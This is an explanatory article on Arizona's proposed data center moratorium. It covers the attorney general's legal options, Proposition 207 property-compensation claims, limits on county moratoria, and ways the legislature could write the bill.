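The deal was a substantial result for the neighbors, though the wells had already failed and the dairy has 12 years to retire the land. The land that Riverview will stop irrigating probably uses more than a hundred times as much water each year as Colossus 3 would need for its one-time fill. That would be true even if the fields used only one acre-foot per acre. Mayes used the deal to illustrate a lesson she said she had learned from regulating utilities and now applied to SpaceX: "you better get it in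 writing."

A nuisance case over groundwater would be weak against a data center that kept its promise not to pump any. Noise could be a better basis, especially in Ahwatukee, where homes are close to the site. Even there, much of the evidence would not exist until the cooling fans and generators were running.

Environmental law can apply earlier, since a company may need a permit before it installs equipment that pollutes the air. If SpaceX brought in gas turbines without the required permits, the state could act on the violation without first proving harm to a neighbor. Mayes told the town hall that Colossus 3 would need other permits even if the county approved it.

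Mayes also promised to use antitrust law aggressively. That law mainly bars companies from fixing prices, dividing up markets or abusing a monopoly. It could apply if developers or power suppliers colluded illegally, but it offers no obvious way to challenge a single data center for using too much electricity.

These tools all work case by case, and her office could not investigate and sue over each of the more than 180 existing and planned data centers on its list. To stop projects before companies build them, she needs the legislature to act.

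### The bill and the residents' vote

"A moratorium proposal is going to be proposed in this session," Mayes told the town hall. "I will be supporting that." She said her office would help draft it, so the office will have a chance to settle what she left open in August, including what size of project the moratorium would cover and what would end it.

Her office also plans to publish principles for handling data center proposals. One would give residents a vote on each project, though the legislature would first have to authorize these votes. Arizonans can already try to overturn a rezoning by referendum, but the Ahwatukee project didn't need a rezoning because the 1996 zoning already allowed it. A law requiring a vote on every large data center would cover such projects too.

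It would also have to say who votes. Ahwatukee is a small part of Phoenix, so in a citywide vote, people who would never hear Menlo's campus would heavily outnumber those living beside it. A vote limited to the neighborhood would give the neighbors much more say, but it would let a few thousand people decide on a project that brings tax revenue to the whole city. Cochise County would face a similar choice between a countywide vote and one for the people around Willcox.

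Under Arizona's constitution, most new laws take effect about 90 days after the legislative session ends, so if lawmakers finished in June 2027, a moratorium would begin in September. An emergency measure can take effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, and Democrats would probably need some Republican votes to pass one.

Opponents could use the same 90 days to collect signatures for a statewide referendum on the moratorium. If they gathered enough, the law would stay on hold until the vote in November 2028.

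## What Arizona's property-rights law could make a halt cost

If Democrats pass a moratorium and Hobbs signs it, landowners could use Proposition 207, the state's 2006 property-rights measure, to demand that the state pay for their losses. The Arizona Republic reported on November 18, 2026, that the law is an obstacle to efforts to restrict the industry, and the Arizona Daily Star ran the same report as *Arizona law could be a costly hurdle for data center crackdown*. Mayes does not appear to have explained how her bill would deal with the law.

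### Who can claim, and from whom

Under the Arizona Legislature's *12-1134. Diminution in value; just compensation*, an owner can claim compensation only if a new law reduces an existing right to use, divide, sell or possess the land, and the property's market value falls as a result. The owner must also have acquired the land before the law was enacted, so someone who bought a site after the legislature passed a moratorium would have no claim.

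The measure covers state laws as well as city and county ones. The Arizona Legislature's *12-1136. Definitions* counts any statute that regulates land use as a land-use law, and the government that enacted the law owes the money. A statewide halt would therefore expose the state budget to claims, even over projects that a city or county had welcomed.

Only someone who holds title to the land can claim compensation. A developer with an option to buy a site can't, nor can a technology company that has agreed to rent the finished building, although the landowner in each case might be able to.

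The owner first demands a specific sum in writing, without having to apply for permission to build. The state then has 90 days to agree on a payment, change or repeal the law, or exempt the parcel with a binding waiver. If it does none of these, the owner can sue. The owner must make a claim within three years of the law's effective date or of the day it first reduced the owner's rights, whichever is later. A court may also award legal fees to an owner who wins, according to Justia's *2010 Arizona Revised Statutes* (2010).

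Lawmakers can't easily exempt a moratorium from the property-rights law, which voters approved in 2006. A 1998 amendment to the state constitution requires a three-quarters vote in each house to change a voter-approved law, and the change must further the law's purpose. The Goldwater Institute, which objects to data center restrictions, would also be an experienced opponent. It helped draft the 2006 law, according to its *Foothills Amicus Brief* (2024).

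### Two illustrative parcels

In this invented example, two neighbors each own 100 acres worth $10 million as farmland. The first parcel is already zoned to allow a data center, which raises its price to $50 million. The second would need rezoning. Buyers give that a one-in-ten chance, so they would pay an extra $4 million, or $14 million. Buyers also value money received a year later at about 9 percent less than money today (a 10 percent annual discount rate).

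| Length of halt | Fall in value, zoned parcel | Fall in value, parcel that needs rezoning |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $3.6 million | $0.4 million |
| Three years | $9.9 million | $1.0 million |
| Permanent | $40 million | $4 million |

If the owner has to wait a year for the zoned parcel's extra $40 million, that money is worth $36.4 million today. The difference is the $3.6 million loss in the first row.

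The first owner has a strong claim because the halt suspends a right that already came with the land. The second owner's claim would probably fail because that owner never had permission to build a data center, and the council could have refused it without paying anything. The second parcel's price falls too, but Proposition 207 compensates owners for losing existing rights, not for lower odds of getting new ones.

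A single rezoning vote can strengthen a landowner's claim to compensation for a halt. On December 10, 2025, Maricopa County's supervisors unanimously approved industrial uses on about 2,000 acres near Buckeye for a planned $25 billion data center hub. Its investors had paid $51 million for the land, or about $25,500 an acre, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *Maricopa County approves rezoning for proposed $25B data center hub* (2025). They would have had little to claim if a halt had come before the vote, but after it they could seek compensation for whatever value the rezoning had added.

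Some owners may have already waived their claims. The Compute Law Blog's *Arizona zoning and land use for AI data centers* notes that developers often have to waive Proposition 207 rights to get a rezoning, which the statute allows. But a waiver written for a city's decision might not cover a later act of the legislature.

### Whether a temporary halt counts as a loss

The statute doesn't mention temporary laws, and no Arizona appeals court appears to have decided whether a moratorium triggers compensation. The state could argue that owners keep their zoning and can use it when the halt ends. The owners would reply that they can't use it now. The legal treatise *Land Use Moratoria* gives them some support, defining a moratorium as a measure that "temporarily suspends a landowner's right to obtain development approvals".

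The owners probably have the stronger argument. The test under the statute is whether a law reduced a right and the property's price, and buyers pay less for land they can't build on for a year. The 90-day period also suggests that a temporary law can lead to compensation if it lasts long enough for the owner to make a demand and wait.

In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium at Lake Tahoe was not automatically a "taking" that required payment under the US Constitution. Governments often cite that ruling, but it would help Arizona less because Proposition 207 gives owners a separate remedy that is easier to obtain. The law covers any reduction in value that results from the loss of an existing right.

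The length of the halt would still affect how much the state owed. The statute measures the loss on the date of enactment, so an appraiser would have to estimate how long buyers expected the halt to last as of that day. With a fixed one-year limit, the zoned parcel in the example loses $3.6 million in value. If the halt lasts "until Arizona has a plan", as Mayes proposed in August, buyers might expect three years or more, and the state could owe more even if the plan came quickly.

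### The claims against Phoenix

Phoenix's city council began requiring a special permit for data centers in the summer of 2025. (Snell & Wilmer's guide dates the city's rules to December 2024, but staff were still proposing them in May 2025.) By early 2026, 11 landowners had filed claims under the state's property-rights law totaling nearly $753 million, according to AZBEX, a publication for Arizona's construction industry. The claims ranged from $10 million to $155.4 million, and any payments would come out of the city's general fund.

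The $753 million is what the owners asked for, and a court could award much less. AZBEX reported a lawsuit by only one owner, West Buckeye Rd LP, which put its loss at more than $54 million on 70 acres, or about $770,000 an acre. The owner also estimated that meeting the new standards would cost at least $9 million. The $54 million figure makes sense only if buyers doubt that the city would grant the special permit.

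In another Proposition 207 case, a trial judge's *Under Advisement Ruling* (2022) found that the availability of a permit was not relevant to damages. The judge rejected the kind of argument cities would like to make, that an owner who can still get a permit hasn't lost much. Other judges don't have to follow a trial court's ruling, but if they followed this one, letting owners apply for exceptions to a state moratorium would not necessarily reduce what the state owed.

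Phoenix can also argue that the owners never had a right to build data centers. The owners say data centers were a permitted use before 2025, but the City of Phoenix's *Staff Report* (2025) says the zoning code neither defined nor listed them, and that the city handled them by "informal interpretation". If a court decided that this practice never created a right, many of the claims could fail. A statewide halt would raise the same question in any city whose code doesn't mention data centers.

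Phoenix has so far mostly avoided finding out what the law would make it pay. It granted waivers to two owners with claims totaling $122.8 million and was considering one for Aligned Data Centers, which wanted $75 million. ABC15's *Phoenix negotiates with developers after data center zoning rules trigger claims* reported that Aligned had planned to turn a vacant office park in north Phoenix into a data center campus. Marana's council is weighing a similar deal with TMR Investors.

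A waiver costs the government no money, but it lets the owner build under the old rules. It also stays with the land, so if the owner sold the site, the buyer would keep the exemption. If the state handled claims the way Phoenix has, the owners with the strongest cases would get waivers. The moratorium would then mostly stop projects that still needed a rezoning, which city councils and county boards can already refuse.

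### Health, safety and nuisance

Proposition 207 exempts laws that protect public health and safety, such as pollution controls. The government has to prove that the exemption applies. In a 2012 decision about Sedona's ban on short-term rentals, the Arizona Court of Appeals held that a city must do more than recite the exemption's wording.

The City of Phoenix said its 2025 rules would "safeguard health and safety", but it still faced claims. Those rules set standards for individual buildings, which a court can compare with a particular danger. A halt that treated a site beside homes in Ahwatukee the same as one miles from anyone would be harder to defend as a health measure.

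Some of Mayes's reasons fit the exemption better than others. Ozone from generators is pollution, and heat and noise can harm people's health, though mostly close to a site. A water shortage might qualify if the state could show a danger to the public supply. Electricity bills and poor consultation probably wouldn't. A pause limited to environmental permits, like New York's, would have a better chance of qualifying than a general halt.

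Proposition 207 also exempts laws against uses that the common law has historically treated as public nuisances. Data centers are too new to fit that description easily. But Mayes can sue a company for creating a nuisance without a new land-use law, so her promise to use nuisance law aggressively is the closest she has come to offering a way around the proposition.

Mayes has taken that approach in a groundwater case, suing the farming company Fondomonte over its pumping in La Paz County. On May 12, 2026, a judge refused to halt the lawsuit, according to *Attorney General Mayes Wins Ruling to Keep Public Nuisance Lawsuit Against Fondomonte* (Arizona Attorney General's Office, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether the pumping was a nuisance.

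### Why Pima County chose four months

The legislature limits local moratoria much more tightly than its own. Its statute *11-833. Standards for enactment of moratorium; land development; limitations; definitions* requires a county to publish notice at least 30 days before a final public hearing and justify the halt in written findings. Pima County voted in mid-August to draft its moratorium and adopted it on September 22, which fits the notice requirement.

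A county can justify a halt by showing that new development would otherwise cause a shortage of water, sewers or streets. Electricity isn't on that list. A county worried about the grid must instead show a "compelling need", which the statute defines as "a clear and imminent danger to the health and safety of the public". On unincorporated land, the county must also find that:

- its existing rules can't prevent irrevocable public harm
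- the alternatives to a moratorium are unsatisfactory
- the halt doesn't unreasonably restrict land outside the affected area
- it has a work plan and a schedule for achieving the moratorium's goals

The statute limits some moratoria to 120 days, the length Pima County chose. Read literally, the limit covers only "urban" land, defined as land inside a city or town of more than 2,900 people, so it doesn't apply to the county. Land outside city limits, where counties control zoning, counts as "rural", and moratoria there have no stated maximum length.

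The odd result may come from careless copying of a similar statute for cities, which is listed on Justia, a legal database. One of the findings for counties refers to "the city or town proposing the moratorium". Pima County probably took its 120 days from the statute anyway, since a landowner could have challenged a longer halt in court. The county would also have had trouble justifying a long halt when its draft zoning rules were nearly ready.

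The short period also limits lawsuits under Proposition 207. An owner can sue only if the law still applies more than 90 days after the demand, so under a 120-day halt, only demands made in about the first 30 days could lead to a lawsuit. Under a one-year state moratorium, that window would be about nine months.

Counties must also let owners apply for waivers based on development agreements or vested rights. The statute defines a vested right as one that an owner establishes by spending "substantial sums of money" under a permit or approval. Project Blue already had a binding agreement with Pima County, so its developer might have gotten a waiver even without the exemption the supervisors added. Project Gravel looks to have a weaker case because it had yet to meet the conditions of a 1969 rezoning.

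These restrictions do not bind the legislature, which can pass a longer moratorium without findings. Including findings would still be wise, because a court would look for evidence if the state relied on the health and safety exemption.

### Kavanagh's 100 data centers

John Kavanagh objected to a moratorium, telling Boan that Arizona already had more than 100 data centers in the pipeline "that they can't stop". His number is close to the 107 tax-break approvals that Mayes cited. If it comes from those approvals, he is treating a tax benefit as permission to build.

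A tax-break certificate gives no right to build and isn't an interest in land, so the state could stop a certified project without owing compensation for the certificate under Proposition 207. But the owner of a new data center has five years to make the required investment, and could lose the tax break if a long halt caused it to miss that deadline. Lawmakers could avoid a dispute over that loss by extending the deadline by the length of the moratorium.

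Zoning gives an owner much more because it establishes what the owner may build, so losing it is the clearest basis for a claim. But the legislature can still suspend that right and risk having to pay for it, and zoning can also expire. The law reproduced in the Farmland Information Center's *9-462.01. Zoning regulations; public hearing; definitions* (2019) lets a city tie a rezoning to a construction schedule and restore the old zoning if the developer misses it. A development agreement is safer because, under the state law on the City of Maricopa's website, it can fix the permitted uses and the size of the buildings for a set period. A county moratorium can't override the agreement's terms on the timing of construction.

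A building permit offers the best protection once the owner has spent heavily in reliance on it, because the owner can then claim a vested right. Stopping a half-finished building could also lead to claims under the state and federal constitutions. Menlo Digital is in roughly this position in Ahwatukee, although it still needed some permits in August.

A power contract secures electricity and its price, but it doesn't authorize construction. Project Blue's contract has a minimum bill, so a halt could leave the customer paying for electricity it couldn't use. If the contract excuses the customer from paying during a halt, the utility's other customers could end up with part of the cost.

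Kavanagh's conclusion is therefore too broad. A moratorium could stop the speculative projects that joined June's rush for tax breaks but still need zoning, and doing so would cost little. His objection is stronger for projects that already have zoning and permits, because stopping those would risk large claims. Nobody has published how many of Arizona's planned data centers have reached that stage, and that number would be more useful for judging his objection than the number of tax breaks.

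### Ways to write the bill

The bill's authors will have to choose between stopping more data centers and reducing the legal cost.

| Approach | What it would stop | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Halt all construction | Nearly every unfinished project, including Menlo's | The largest claims, including from owners with vested rights |
| Halt new approvals, but exempt projects that already have zoning | Projects that need a rezoning or a special permit | Much of the expected growth goes ahead |
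| Apply either halt only above a size limit | Hyperscale sites | Developers split a campus or build just below the limit |
| Pause new grid connections for large users | Projects without a power contract | Developers build their own power plants |

Arizona has exempted approved projects before. A 2009 law temporarily shielded buildings from new city building codes if they had a final site plan or similar approval before June 1 of that year, according to Counsel Stack's *Building code moratorium on residential and commercial buildings*. The law's protection began on June 30, after the cutoff, so developers could not qualify with a last-minute approval. A data center bill could also set a cutoff before its enactment, but an owner who got zoning between the two dates would have an existing right and could seek compensation for it. If Cochise County approves Colossus 3 on December 9, a January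 2027 cutoff would leave the project exempt.

Neighbors may object to such an exemption. Phoenix exempted projects with approved site plans when it tightened its rules, and the Ahwatukee residents seeking $11 million argue that the city improperly let Menlo's project go ahead despite those rules (Klepp, 2026, *Ahwatukee residents will seek $11 million from Phoenix over data center construction*). Proposition 207 doesn't help them, because it compensates owners for limits on their own land, not for what someone builds next door.

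A size limit would reduce the number of claims, and perhaps the value of each. If the state stopped only data centers of 50 MW or more, the owner of a zoned site could still build a smaller one. The owner's loss would then be the difference between the land's value with the larger project allowed and its value with only the smaller one allowed. For a company that needs hundreds of megawatts on one site, that difference could be most of the land's price.

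Limiting grid connections has the best legal prospects of the four, because Proposition 207 exempts laws that don't directly regulate an owner's land. It would also address the question Mayes asked in November about whether Arizona has enough electricity to serve these projects. The state would bar utilities from connecting new users above a certain size until the utilities could show they had enough capacity. The rule would have to cover Salt River Project and the electric cooperatives as well as the utilities the Corporation Commission regulates. Colossus 3 would have to wait for power, while Glendale's Project Eagle, which plans its own plant, could continue.

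Developers would probably argue that a connection limit amounts to a moratorium. They made a similar complaint in 2025, when Phoenix proposed requiring a "will-serve" letter, in which a utility commits to supplying a project. Rose Law Group Reporter's *Phoenix Planning Committee Villages Oppose Rush to Data Center Killing Ordinance* listed concerns about "moratorium issues" with the letter among the reasons for delay, and said only 4 of the city's 15 village planning committees had backed the ordinance as written. A court might agree if the limit applied only to data centers. A rule for every large user would look less like a land-use law but would also delay chip factories and other plants that the state wants.

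A fixed end date would make claims smaller and easier to estimate, whatever the bill stops. For example, the Arizona Legislature's *residential developments; new regulations; moratorium*, a bill to keep cities from adding rules for new housing, would run through June 30, 2028, and then be repealed automatically. A data center bill should also specify which agency can grant waivers, because the 90 days to respond to a claim could run out while the legislature is out of session.
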